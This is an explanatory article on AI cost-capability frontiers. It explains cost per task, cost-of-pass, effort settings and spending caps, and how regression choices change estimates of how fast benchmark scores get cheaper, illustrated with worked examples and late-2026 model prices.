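# Cost and capability frontiers of AI models, and how well their movement can be predicted

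## What a cost-capability frontier is

A cost-capability frontier is the set of AI models that no other model beats on both cost and score, on one benchmark at one date. It shows the best score that each amount of money can buy. A list of top scores omits cost, so it doesn't show how quickly the cost of matching an old record falls or how much a new record costs. The idea comes from economics, where a production frontier shows the most output that a given technology can get from inputs such as labour and materials. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models, with money as the input and correct answers as the output.

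### Benchmarks, tokens and prices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, which lets researchers compare models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Some benchmarks need only one reply per task, while others have the model work through many steps with software tools, and one attempt can use millions of tokens.

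A token is a piece of text, either a short word or part of a word, and companies bill for the use of their models by the token. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at roughly 75 English words. Input tokens, which the user supplies, usually cost less than output tokens, which the model generates. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens as they work on a problem before answering. OpenAI does not show these in the answer but bills them as output, so a one-line reply can cost far more than its length suggests.

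In November 2026 a million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cost $8 as input and $40 as output, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by a firm that tests models and records their prices. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10. Suppose a task takes 10,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. Astra would cost 8 cents for the input and 20 cents for the output, 28 cents in all, and Sol would cost 7 cents. But if Sol needed 30,000 output tokens to get through the same problem, its bill would come to 32 cents, and the model with the lower token price would be the more expensive one. For this reason careful comparisons use cost per task: the money spent on one attempt at one benchmark task, which is tokens used times their prices. (Failed attempts cost money too. Cost-of-pass, the expected spending needed to get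 one correct answer, allows for them by dividing cost per attempt by the success rate.)

Users can also change what a model costs them by adjusting its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many tokens it uses to think before it answers. Anthropic offers five levels on its newest Claude models, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a signal rather than a strict budget, so at low effort Claude still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level. One model therefore gives several points on a chart of cost against score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025, and treated Claude 3.7 at each of its reasoning levels as a separate model. The setting matters when comparing models because a strong model at low effort can beat an older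 one at high effort. An Anthropic tutorial reports that this happens often, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in promoting its newer models.

### Which models are on the frontier

Suppose five imaginary models are tested on one benchmark. Model A costs $0.01 a task and scores 30%, B costs $0.05 and scores 55%, C costs $0.10 and scores 50%, D costs $1 and scores 80%, and E costs $20 and scores 85%. A buyer who cares only about cost and score has no reason to pick C, since B scores higher at half the cost. C is dominated, meaning that another model scores at least as high, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. Two models with the same cost and the same score do not dominate each other, so a tie eliminates neither. The other four models form the frontier. E is on it even though it costs twenty times as much as D for five more points, because no cheaper model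 reaches 85%. Whether those points are worth an extra $19 a task depends on the buyer.

There are two ways to read such a frontier. One starts from a budget *b* and looks for the best score within it:

S(*b*) = the highest score among models that cost at most *b*.

The other starts from a threshold score *s*, a fixed benchmark score whose cheapest price is of interest over time:

P(*s*) = the lowest cost among models that score at least *s*.

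In the example, S($0.50) is 55% because no model costs between 10 cents and a dollar, and P(60%) is $1 because D is the cheapest model that scores at least 60%. The frontier is a staircase whose steps depend on which models have been tested. If an untested model could score 60% for 20 cents, the measured P(60%) would be five times too high.

On real frontiers, different models occupy different parts. *OpenGCUA* (2026), a paper on models that operate a computer, set the same spending cap for every task in part of the OSWorld-v2 benchmark and scored any attempt that exceeded it as zero. As the cap rose, the highest scorer changed from Qwen3.8-Flash to GLM-5.3-Flash, then to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and eventually to GPT-6 Astra. When the cap was on time instead of money, GPT-6 Astra scored higher at most limits. This result is exploratory, but it suggests that a cheap model may be slow. Gundlach and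 colleagues found that on GPQA Diamond in November 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up much of the low-cost and middle parts of the frontier, while closed models were mostly at the top. A year later, OpenAI's models occupied most of the frontier based on cost per task across Artificial Analysis's own set of tests, and Anthropic's and Meta's models occupied the rest.

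AI has no single cost-capability frontier, because the frontier depends on the benchmark as much as on the date. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, Erol and colleagues found that small, cheap models were the most cost-effective for basic arithmetic and word problems, large models for questions that depend on knowledge, and reasoning models for hard mathematics, despite their higher token prices.

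### How the frontier moves

A year later in the imaginary example, two more models come out. F costs $0.05 and scores 80%, and G costs $30 and scores 95%.

| Model | Cost per task | Score | On the frontier at first? | On the frontier a year later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.01 | 30% | yes | yes |
| B | $0.05 | 55% | yes | no, F dominates it |
| C | $0.10 | 50% | no, B dominates it | no |
| D | $1 | 80% | yes | no, F dominates it |
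| E | $20 | 85% | yes | yes |
| F | $0.05 | 80% | not yet released | yes |
| G | $30 | 95% | not yet released | yes |

The price of an 80% score has fallen from $1 to 5 cents. Real prices have also fallen this much. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. At the end of January 2025, the cheapest option was a new OpenAI reasoning model at 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

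The size of the fall depends on the threshold. In the example, the cost of reaching 80% fell twentyfold in a year, but reaching 85% still costs $20 because the only new model above 85% is more expensive than E. Reaching 55% also still costs 5 cents.

A fixed budget can also buy a higher score over time. Five cents used to buy 55% and now buys 80%. The gain also depends on the budget. One cent still buys 30%, and one dollar still buys 80%, though that score now costs only five cents. Gundlach and colleagues saw something similar when they capped the cost of running a benchmark. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, models costing $0.10 took about three months to match the scores of $1 models. On GPQA Diamond, progress under a low cap largely stalled while the best score without a cap kept rising.

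Meanwhile the record score, the highest any model has reached by a given date at any cost, has become more expensive. It was 85% at $20 and is now 95% at $30. This can happen even as prices fall on the same benchmark in the same year. As Gundlach and colleagues explain, if the price of running a model falls tenfold but the next one percent of performance takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

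### What "saturated" can mean

People call a benchmark saturated when they mean quite different things, and a forecast of "saturation" is of little use until somebody says which.

Often they mean that the best models' scores can barely rise any further. The ceiling date is the date when the record score comes close to the highest score the benchmark allows, which may be somewhat below 100% because benchmarks can contain questions with a wrong answer key. The ceiling date doesn't depend on price. If 95% counts as close, the ceiling date in the example is the date of G's release, even though G costs $30 a task.

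The affordability date, when a given score first costs less than a stated limit such as the human price, matters more to anyone paying the bill. If a person would do each task for 50 cents, a score of 80% became affordable when F came out, and 95% still costs sixty times the limit. With a limit of $2, 80% became affordable a year earlier, with D. A middling score can become affordable long before a benchmark's ceiling date, while the top scores may not become affordable until long after it.

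A plateau is the stretch of a single model's curve where more spending adds almost nothing to its score. Anthropic's advice on Claude Fable 5.2 describes one at the "max" setting, which costs more than the level below it, often for only a small gain. The cutoff for a plateau is a convention. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, gave models budgets of millions of tokens per attempt. They counted a curve as level if the last doubling of the budget raised the score at a rate below one percentage point per tenfold increase, which is a gain of less than about 0.3 points from that doubling. By that standard, if D and E were one model on two effort settings, and its tokens rose in step with its cost, it would not yet be on a plateau, because five points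 for twenty times the money is about 3.8 points per tenfold increase.

Their results show that a model's score can stop rising well below the maximum. On the hard version of HealthBench, a test of medical answers, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, yet the median score was only 0.38 out of 1. On a simulated 32-step cyberattack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it could not complete the remaining steps, while the much newer Claude Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score that was still short of the maximum. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, none of the six models had levelled off at 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a flat curve can result from the test set-up, such as a limit on the number of steps, so a plateau found in one laboratory may not appear in another. A plateau also applies only to the model tested, and the next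 release will have its own curve.

### Who needs a forecast

Cost-capability frontiers are most obviously useful to people trying to judge when AI will do work for less than humans. Erol and colleagues treat a human expert as another option alongside the models, with a cost per task equal to the expert's pay for the time the task takes. The affordability date is then the day a model first does the task for less. An employer deciding whether to hire or wait needs that date and can learn little about it from a record score.

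The people who run benchmarks have to budget for them. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a single run of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, now costs thousands of dollars for some models. A university group that cannot pay for the most expensive runs will publish scores that understate what the models can do. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the public ranking for ARC-AGI, plots performance against cost per task, so readers can at least see the spending.

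Policymakers have to watch both ends of the frontier. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the expensive end shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the cheap end shows how accessible a capability is and how people with less money could misuse it. If a model can carry out a cyberattack for $10,000, a few groups can use it, but many more could at $10. Policymakers have until the price falls that far to prepare.

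How long a model takes to become cheaper than a human depends heavily on how fast its price falls. The price-fall factor is how many times cheaper a threshold score becomes in one year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts it at 13×, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 5× to 10×. In the earlier example, a 95% score costs $30 from a model and 50 cents from a human. The model would become cheaper after about 19 months at 13× a year, or about two and a half years at 5×. Both estimates assume that the rate holds, and there are reasons to doubt it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses a price index for AI services built from public data, reports that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell. Roodman and Bye also leave open whether their trend will continue.

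## Working out what a solved task costs

Placing a model on a cost-capability frontier requires a score and a cost, and the score is usually easier to get. A benchmark has a fixed way of marking answers, but there is no agreed way of calculating what those answers cost. Evaluators have to decide which tokens to count, whose prices to use, how many runs to average and which other expenses to include. Some of these decisions change the result severalfold.

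### Counting tokens

Providers charge separate prices for input and output tokens, and count reasoning tokens as output. They charge much less for cached tokens, which are input the provider has recently processed and stored. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis lists cached tokens at $0.40 per million, a twentieth of the ordinary input price of $8.

The discount hardly matters for a single exam question, but it matters a great deal for an agent (a model that works through a job in many steps with software tools) because the agent rereads the whole history of the job at each step. Suppose Astra starts with 22,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 40 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and its tools return another 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens a step. By the end, Astra has read 2.44 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 were new.

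| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $8.00 | $0.80 |
| Cached input | 2,340,000 | $0.40 | $0.94 |
| Output, including reasoning | 20,000 | $40.00 | $0.80 |
| Total | | | $2.54 |

Without the discount the same job would cost $20.32, eight times as much.

Input outweighs output just as heavily in real workloads. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the token counts for Anthropic's strongest public model at its highest effort setting. Over the firm's whole set of tests, the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, a ratio of about 100 to 1. At full price, the input would have cost about $226,000 and the output $11,000. Anthropic discounts cached tokens by 98%, so the input would have cost only about $4,500 if all of it had come from the cache. The actual cost depends on the hit rate, the share of input that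 comes from the cache.

Artificial Analysis estimates it by combining the token counts each provider reports with live measurements of the model's typical hit rate, because the rate during one test run could be a fluke. Some providers also charge extra for storing new input in the cache. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) records a 25% surcharge on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which would add 20 cents to the job above.

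### Choosing a provider

Several companies may sell the same model. On 18 November 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price tracker ModelIndex, listed the model at $8 and $40 from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, with a 10% higher price for the Amazon and Microsoft services tied to the United States. Prices can vary more for open-weight models, since each hosting company sets its own.

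Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest market price at each date, both to find the minimum cost of a benchmark run and to avoid mixing slow, cheap services with fast, expensive ones. The lowest input and output prices sometimes came from different companies, but the team found that this made a negligible difference. They excluded prices of zero because free trials don't reflect what a model costs.

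A buyer with someone waiting for the answer may prefer the fastest service. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 averages $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's tests. Fast mode would raise the cost to about $53 and cut the time to 18 minutes at best. Both prices are valid for the same work, so a frontier should use the same kind of service for every model.

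### How cheaper tokens can cost more

Fable 5.2 also shows why token prices are a poor guide. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic priced the new model 20% lower. Yet when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations, in October, Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 a task at maximum effort. Fable 5.2 costs about twice as much. For a bill to double while prices fall by a fifth, the model has to use about two and a half times as many tokens. (Artificial Analysis made a small update to the index between the two measurements, which may explain part of the gap.)

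Models with identical token prices can also cost very different amounts per task. Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, both small models, each cost 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives them the same score but reports a cost of 14 cents per task for Muse Ember and 41 cents for Haiku.

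A model with more expensive tokens can cost no more per task if it uses fewer of them, though this can depend on the benchmark. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks it needed only a third as many, so Artificial Analysis found that the two models cost about the same per task, and Astra scored two points higher. On the broader Intelligence Index, Astra saved fewer tokens and cost more for the same score.

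A task's cost depends on the number of steps the model takes as well as the length of its answers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and took roughly three times as many steps, rereading its history at each one. Without its launch discount, Sonnet 5 would have cost more per task than Claude Opus 4.8, which belongs to Anthropic's larger and normally more expensive line.

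### Averaging the runs and adding other charges

A language model given the same task twice may answer differently and use a different number of tokens, so a single run gives an unreliable estimate of both score and cost. Artificial Analysis runs its set of coding tasks three times and its research-level physics problems five times. It runs AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects with thousands of source files, only once.

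Cost per task also depends on how the costs of different tests are averaged. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it divided the total bill by the total number of tasks. By November it was averaging the cost within each evaluation and weighting that average by the evaluation's share of the index. Of the 5,156 tasks now in the index, 3,000 (58%) are short factual questions that count for only 15% of the index, so dividing the total bill by the number of tasks would mostly measure the cost of answering those questions.

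Costs from different versions of an index shouldn't be plotted on one trend line. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at $3.26 a task in late September. Four weeks later, the same model cost $6.24 a task on a new set of tests, with token prices unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol went from $0.72 to $1.27. A trend line through these points would wrongly show the price of AI nearly doubling in a month.

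The last step is to add the costs that tokens don't cover. Erol and colleagues include charges for outside services that the model uses. Artificial Analysis's cost per task includes only tokens, although its agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that it rents from another company. If a sandbox cost 10 cents an hour, a 44-minute task would cost 7 cents more. That is negligible next to $26.54, but it would raise the bill by half for a model whose tokens cost 14 cents, so these extras matter more as models get cheaper.

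### From the cost of an attempt to the cost of a correct answer

Cost per task is the price of trying. To get the price of succeeding, Erol and colleagues define two quantities for a model *m* and a problem *p*. *C* is the expected cost of one attempt, and *R* is the probability that an attempt gives a correct answer. If the buyer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the chance that the first success comes on attempt *k* is (1 − *R*)^(*k*−1) × *R*, and the average number of attempts works out at 1/*R*. Each attempt costs *C*, so the cost-of-pass is

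*v*(*m*, *p*) = *C* / *R*.

Suppose one model costs 2 cents an attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. It needs five attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass, the average cost of a correct answer, is 10 cents. A second model costs 8 cents an attempt but succeeds 90% of the time, so its cost-of-pass is slightly lower, at 8.9 cents. Its cost is also more predictable. The first model has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, while the second has a 1% chance of failing twice in a row.

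If a model never succeeds, *R* is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite. That is sensible if the model can't do the task, but it can be misleading when there are few runs. A model with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts, which would give an infinite estimate for a task that really costs 10 cents to solve. With 100 attempts, the estimate would usually fall between about 8 and 13 cents.

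The frontier cost-of-pass for a problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert is almost always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is the pay for one attempt. Where they could, they got pay and time figures from the people who built the benchmark. Otherwise they used substitutes such as the time limit of a mathematics contest or the going rate for specialist tutors.

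An expert who earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes for a task costs $10. If the best model's cost-of-pass is $12, the frontier is $10 and the human is cheaper. The $10 figure assumes the expert is always right. An expert who is right only 80% of the time costs $12.50 per correct answer by the same formula, which makes the model cheaper.

For a whole benchmark, Erol and colleagues find the cheapest option for each problem and average the results. In early 2025 they reported what a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest would cost with a human expert and one model available. With OpenAI's o3-mini the average was $2.03, and with the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B it was $15.33, although Llama's tokens were much cheaper. Whenever the model was hopeless the human had to do the problem at full price, and Llama was hopeless far more often. (Tracking this frontier over time, they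 found that the cost of hard mathematics roughly halved every few months.)

Choosing the cheapest option for each problem also assumes that the buyer knows in advance which one is cheapest. A buyer who has to use one model for all the work will pay more than the frontier cost.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the buyer can recognise a failure at no cost. This is close to true for a program with good automatic tests, but much less so for a legal opinion or a market analysis. If checking costs money, that cost has to be added to every attempt. With a one-cent check, the two models above cost 15 cents and 10 cents per correct answer. If a person has to spend a dollar's worth of time checking each answer, they cost $5.10 and $1.20. Adding a checking cost always favours the more reliable model, and here it turns a small gap in cost-of-pass into a large one.

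A check that makes mistakes causes a worse problem, because it can make an unreliable model look like the better buy. Suppose the check catches 90% of wrong answers. The cheap model then appears to cost 7.1 cents per accepted answer, less than the reliable model's 8.8 cents, but 29% of its accepted answers are wrong, compared with about 1% for the reliable model. If no check is possible, the buyer can only pay once and accept whatever answer comes back, so the success rate matters far more than the ratio. The buyer could instead ask the model several times and take the most common answer, but Erol and colleagues found that such methods rarely improved results enough to justify the extra cost.

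The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the chance of success on the next attempt. A benchmark score of 20% can mean that a model has a one-in-five chance on every problem, or that it always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the others. At 2 cents per attempt, dividing cost by score gives 10 cents per solved problem in both cases. In the second case, though, the solvable problems cost 2 cents each, and the model won't solve the others however many attempts it makes.

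This is why Erol and colleagues define *R* separately for each problem. If a model costs 8 cents an attempt and solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its costs-of-pass are 8.9 cents and 80 cents, which average 44 cents. Dividing 8 cents by the overall success rate of 50% would give 16 cents. That is a fair price per correct answer if the buyer doesn't mind which problem gets solved, but it's far too low for someone who needs both.

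Outside a benchmark, attempts may also affect each other. A benchmark can reset everything after a failure, but an agent that emails the wrong customer can't unsend the message by trying again. AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, partly accounts for this by giving no credit for a task if the model breaks something it should have left alone. A cost-of-pass still leaves out the cost of repairing the damage.

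### Effort settings and spending caps

Each effort setting of a model is a separate point on the chart, and the points can be far apart. On the October version of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for 98 cents a task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04. In September, Artificial Analysis found that every effort level of GPT-6.1 Sol was on the frontier. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, similarly plots performance against spending for long tasks.

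Testing models only at their highest effort setting can leave large gaps in a frontier, but running a strong model at lower effort isn't always good value. At low effort, Opus 5.5 costs seven times as much as Muse Ember and scores a point lower. *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), from the French technology magazine LeMagIT, similarly concludes that Fable 5.2 is worth using only at high effort.

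The buyer has to pick the setting before seeing the answer. A researcher who goes through the results afterwards and picks the cheapest setting that happened to solve each task will get a lower cost than a buyer could achieve.

Under a spending cap, an attempt that runs out of money before finishing counts as a failure, and the money spent on it still counts as a cost. Suppose that of ten attempts at a task, four succeed at a cost of 50 cents each, two at $1 each, two at $4 each, and two never succeed and keep spending until something stops them.

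| Cap per attempt | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost-of-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3.20 | 80% | $4.00 |
| $4 | $2.00 | 80% | $2.50 |
| $1 | $0.80 | 60% | $1.33 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | 40% | $1.25 |

Lowering the cap from $10 to $4 saves money without lowering the score, because the extra $6 went only to the two attempts that failed anyway. Lowering it further makes each correct answer cheaper but also lowers the score, so the same model appears at several points on the chart. The low caps work only if retrying helps. If the expensive successes came from a problem that always takes $4 to solve, no number of 50-cent attempts would solve it.

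The cost of a solved task includes the money spent on failed attempts. With the $10 cap, the eight successful attempts cost $1.50 each on average. Reporting that figure would understate the cost-of-pass by more than half.

Many benchmarks cap steps or tokens instead of money, and the cap isn't always obvious from the published score. AutomationBench-AA stops a model after 50 steps and AA-Briefcase after 500. A limit on steps favours models that do more in each step, even if those steps are expensive. When a capped model fails, it helps to know whether it gave a wrong answer or reached the cap, because only the second kind of failure might disappear with a higher cap.

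### Why the price is not the provider's cost

All these calculations use the price a company charges, which may be well above or below its cost of running the model. Gundlach and colleagues expect open-weight models to sell for close to the cost of the computing they need, because a host that charged much more would lose its customers to another. The only seller of a popular model can charge a larger margin. It can also offer a temporary discount to attract users, as Anthropic did when it launched Sonnet 5.

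Prices from late 2026 seem to reflect competition as well as cost. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 per million tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, also down from $10 and $50. Two different models are unlikely to have become cheaper to run by exactly the same amount in the same fortnight.

This makes no difference to buyers, because the price is what they pay, but it means that a model can move on the chart without changing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat every price change as a new data point, which gave them 138 points from 93 models on GPQA Diamond. When a company hasn't set a public price, somebody has to guess one, which is how the cost of OpenAI's o3-preview came to be disputed.

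### The frontier in November 2026

Artificial Analysis published enough scores and costs in late October and November 2026 to draw a rough frontier for its Intelligence Index. Two of the costs below are estimates based on GPT-6 Astra, which cost $6.24 a task. Artificial Analysis put the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol at about 15% of that, or 94 cents. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra, for a score of about 62, but gave no cost in dollars. If GPT-6.2 Astra used the same number of tokens as GPT-6 Astra at prices 20% lower, it would cost about $5 a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, so the real cost may be lower, though OpenAI is not a neutral source.

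| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Date of cost figure | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, extra high | 34 | $0.12 | 9 November | yes |
| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 | 9 November | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 | 17 November | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | about $5 | 17 November | yes, if the estimate is right |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 | November | yes |
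| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 36 | $0.41 | 9 November | no, Muse Ember dominates it |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $0.58 | 9 November | no, Muse Ember dominates it |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, max | 33 | $0.60 | 9 November | no, Muse Ember dominates it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 | 27 October | no, Muse Ember dominates it |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 | 27 October | no, GPT-6.2 Sol dominates it |
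| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 | 27 October | no, GPT-6.2 Sol dominates it |
| Muse Wonder, max | 44 | $6.95 | 9 November | no, GPT-6.2 Sol dominates it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 59 | $10.04 | 27 October | no, if the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra is right |

Artificial Analysis's full chart has more steps than this, probably because lower effort settings of OpenAI's models fill the wide gap between 36 and 57. On 17 November it included no model from Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, or from any Chinese company. OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, isn't competitive at the bottom either. Meta AI Research's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's results, shows Muse Ember ahead of Luna at every effort setting.

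On these figures, a dollar per task buys a score of 57. Raising the score from 36 to 57 multiplies the cost per task by about seven, and raising it from 57 to 65 multiplies the cost by another 28. Several of the dominated models were only weeks old. GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of September, and by mid-November a model from the same company had matched its score at about a seventh of the cost.

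These are costs per attempted task. Dividing them by the scores would not give costs-of-pass, because a score of 57 doesn't mean that a model solved 57% of the tasks. The index includes ratings from head-to-head comparisons of office work, and it gives some credit to models that decline to answer instead of guessing. A cost per solved task has to be calculated from the cost and success rate on a single benchmark with a clear pass mark.

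## Measuring how fast a fixed score gets cheaper

A single frontier shows prices on one date. To measure how fast AI gets cheaper, researchers choose a threshold score, find the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that price over time. Most estimates use some version of this method, yet they range from less than 2× to 900× a year. Much of the gap comes from choices that look like technicalities, so it helps to work through a small example before comparing the studies.

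### The threshold method

Let P(*s*, *t*) be the lowest price of a threshold score *s* on date *t*. A chart of P over time looks like a staircase going down. Each model that reaches the threshold more cheaply than the last makes a step, and the price stays flat until the next one arrives. Researchers then fit the line

ln P(*s*, *t*) = *a* − *b* × *t*,

with *t* in years. A price that falls by the same proportion every year becomes a straight line once it is on a logarithmic scale, and the slope *b* gives the price-fall factor, which is e^*b*. If *b* is 2.3, the threshold score gets about ten times cheaper each year.

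Some studies instead report a halving time, the number of months the price takes to halve. It equals 12 × ln 2 / *b*, or 3.6 months in this case. Others give the percentage fall per quarter. A price that falls by a fraction *q* every quarter becomes 1/(1 − *q*)⁴ times cheaper in a year, so a 44% fall per quarter also makes it about 10× cheaper in a year.

### Six prices for GPT-4's score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applied the method to six benchmarks in a 2025 study by Cottier and colleagues. One of the thresholds is the 33% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond. This is a low threshold because the questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Six models were, in turn, the cheapest to reach it.

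| Release date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

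Between the first and last rows, the price fell from $37.50 to $0.12 in 1.75 years, a factor of 312, or about 27× a year. The line through all six points has a slope of about 3.75, which gives a little over 42× a year and which Epoch AI reports as 40×. The line is steeper because it starts at $53, well above GPT-4's price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

Other reasonable ways of summarising the same six prices give other answers.

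| Calculation | Price-fall factor |
|---|---|
| First and last rows only | 27× |
| Line through all six rows | 42× |
| Line through the first five rows, stopping in May 2024 | 76× |
| Line through the lowest price on the 14th of each month | 90× |
| Line through all six rows, with time and price swapped in the regression | 140× |

Ending the measurement in May 2024 gives a faster fall because the price barely changed over the next seven months. Monthly sampling weights each price by how long it lasted. GPT-4's price counts eight times, while Mistral Large's $6, which was the lowest price for only a week, doesn't count at all.

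The last row of the table needs more explanation. Ordinary regression treats the dates as exact and minimises the squared gaps in price between the points and the line. Reverse regression treats the prices as exact and minimises the squared gaps in time. Whenever the points don't all fall on one line, reverse regression gives a steeper slope. Ordinary regression is the right choice for estimating the price on a given date, but there is some reason to use reverse regression for estimating an affordability date, which is the date when a given price arrives.

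Six points are too few to determine which answer is right. The standard 95% confidence interval around the 42× figure runs from about 2× to 800×, and it assumes the points are independent, which the steps of a staircase aren't.

Even with more data, the estimate depends on the direction of the regression. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and improves it over several rounds. Its results cover two years of models and allow a score threshold at every five percentage points from 5% to 55%. Ordinary regression on the pooled prices gives a halving time of 2.37 months, or a 33× fall per year. Reverse regression gives 1.67 months, or 146×. Deming regression, which allows for errors in both time and price, gives 1.99 months, or 65×. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with only about a year of results, the range is wider, from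 31× with ordinary regression to about 3,200× with reverse regression.

### From 9× to 900×

Epoch AI found that prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 across its six benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond alone, the factor varies over most of that range, depending on which model's score is the threshold. Repeating the ordinary regression on Epoch AI's prices gives these results.

| Threshold score | First model to set it | Models in the series | Time covered | Price-fall factor |
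|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | 21 months | 42× |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 13 months | 47× |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | 7 months | about 880× |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 8 months | about 240× |

The price of scoring 53% fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, a factor of about 62. The annual figure of 880 times assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls it measured came from the most recent year and might not persist.

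The 53% series also depends heavily on Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft that is the last model in three of the table's four series. If Epoch AI had left it out, two other cheap models released over the next eight weeks, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, would have taken its place, and the factor would have been roughly 150×.

The 9× figure comes from MMLU, an older general-knowledge exam, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 68% as the threshold. That series runs for 19 months and starts at only $2 per million tokens, so it had much less room to fall than one that starts at GPT-4's price.

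### Pricing whole tasks

Epoch AI's 2025 study tracks the price of tokens, while later studies mostly track the cost of running a whole benchmark or answering one question.

Gundlach and colleagues did this for GPQA Diamond, the AIME mathematics problems and SWE-bench Verified, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Instead of following one threshold at a time, they put models with different scores into a single regression:

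ln(cost of the benchmark run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t*.

The logit of a score *s* between 0 and 1 is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 90% to 95% is a larger change than going from 50% to 60%. The β₁ term accounts for higher scores costing more. β₂ is the yearly change in the log cost of any given score, and the price-fall factor is e^(−β₂). The team kept only models that no earlier model dominated.

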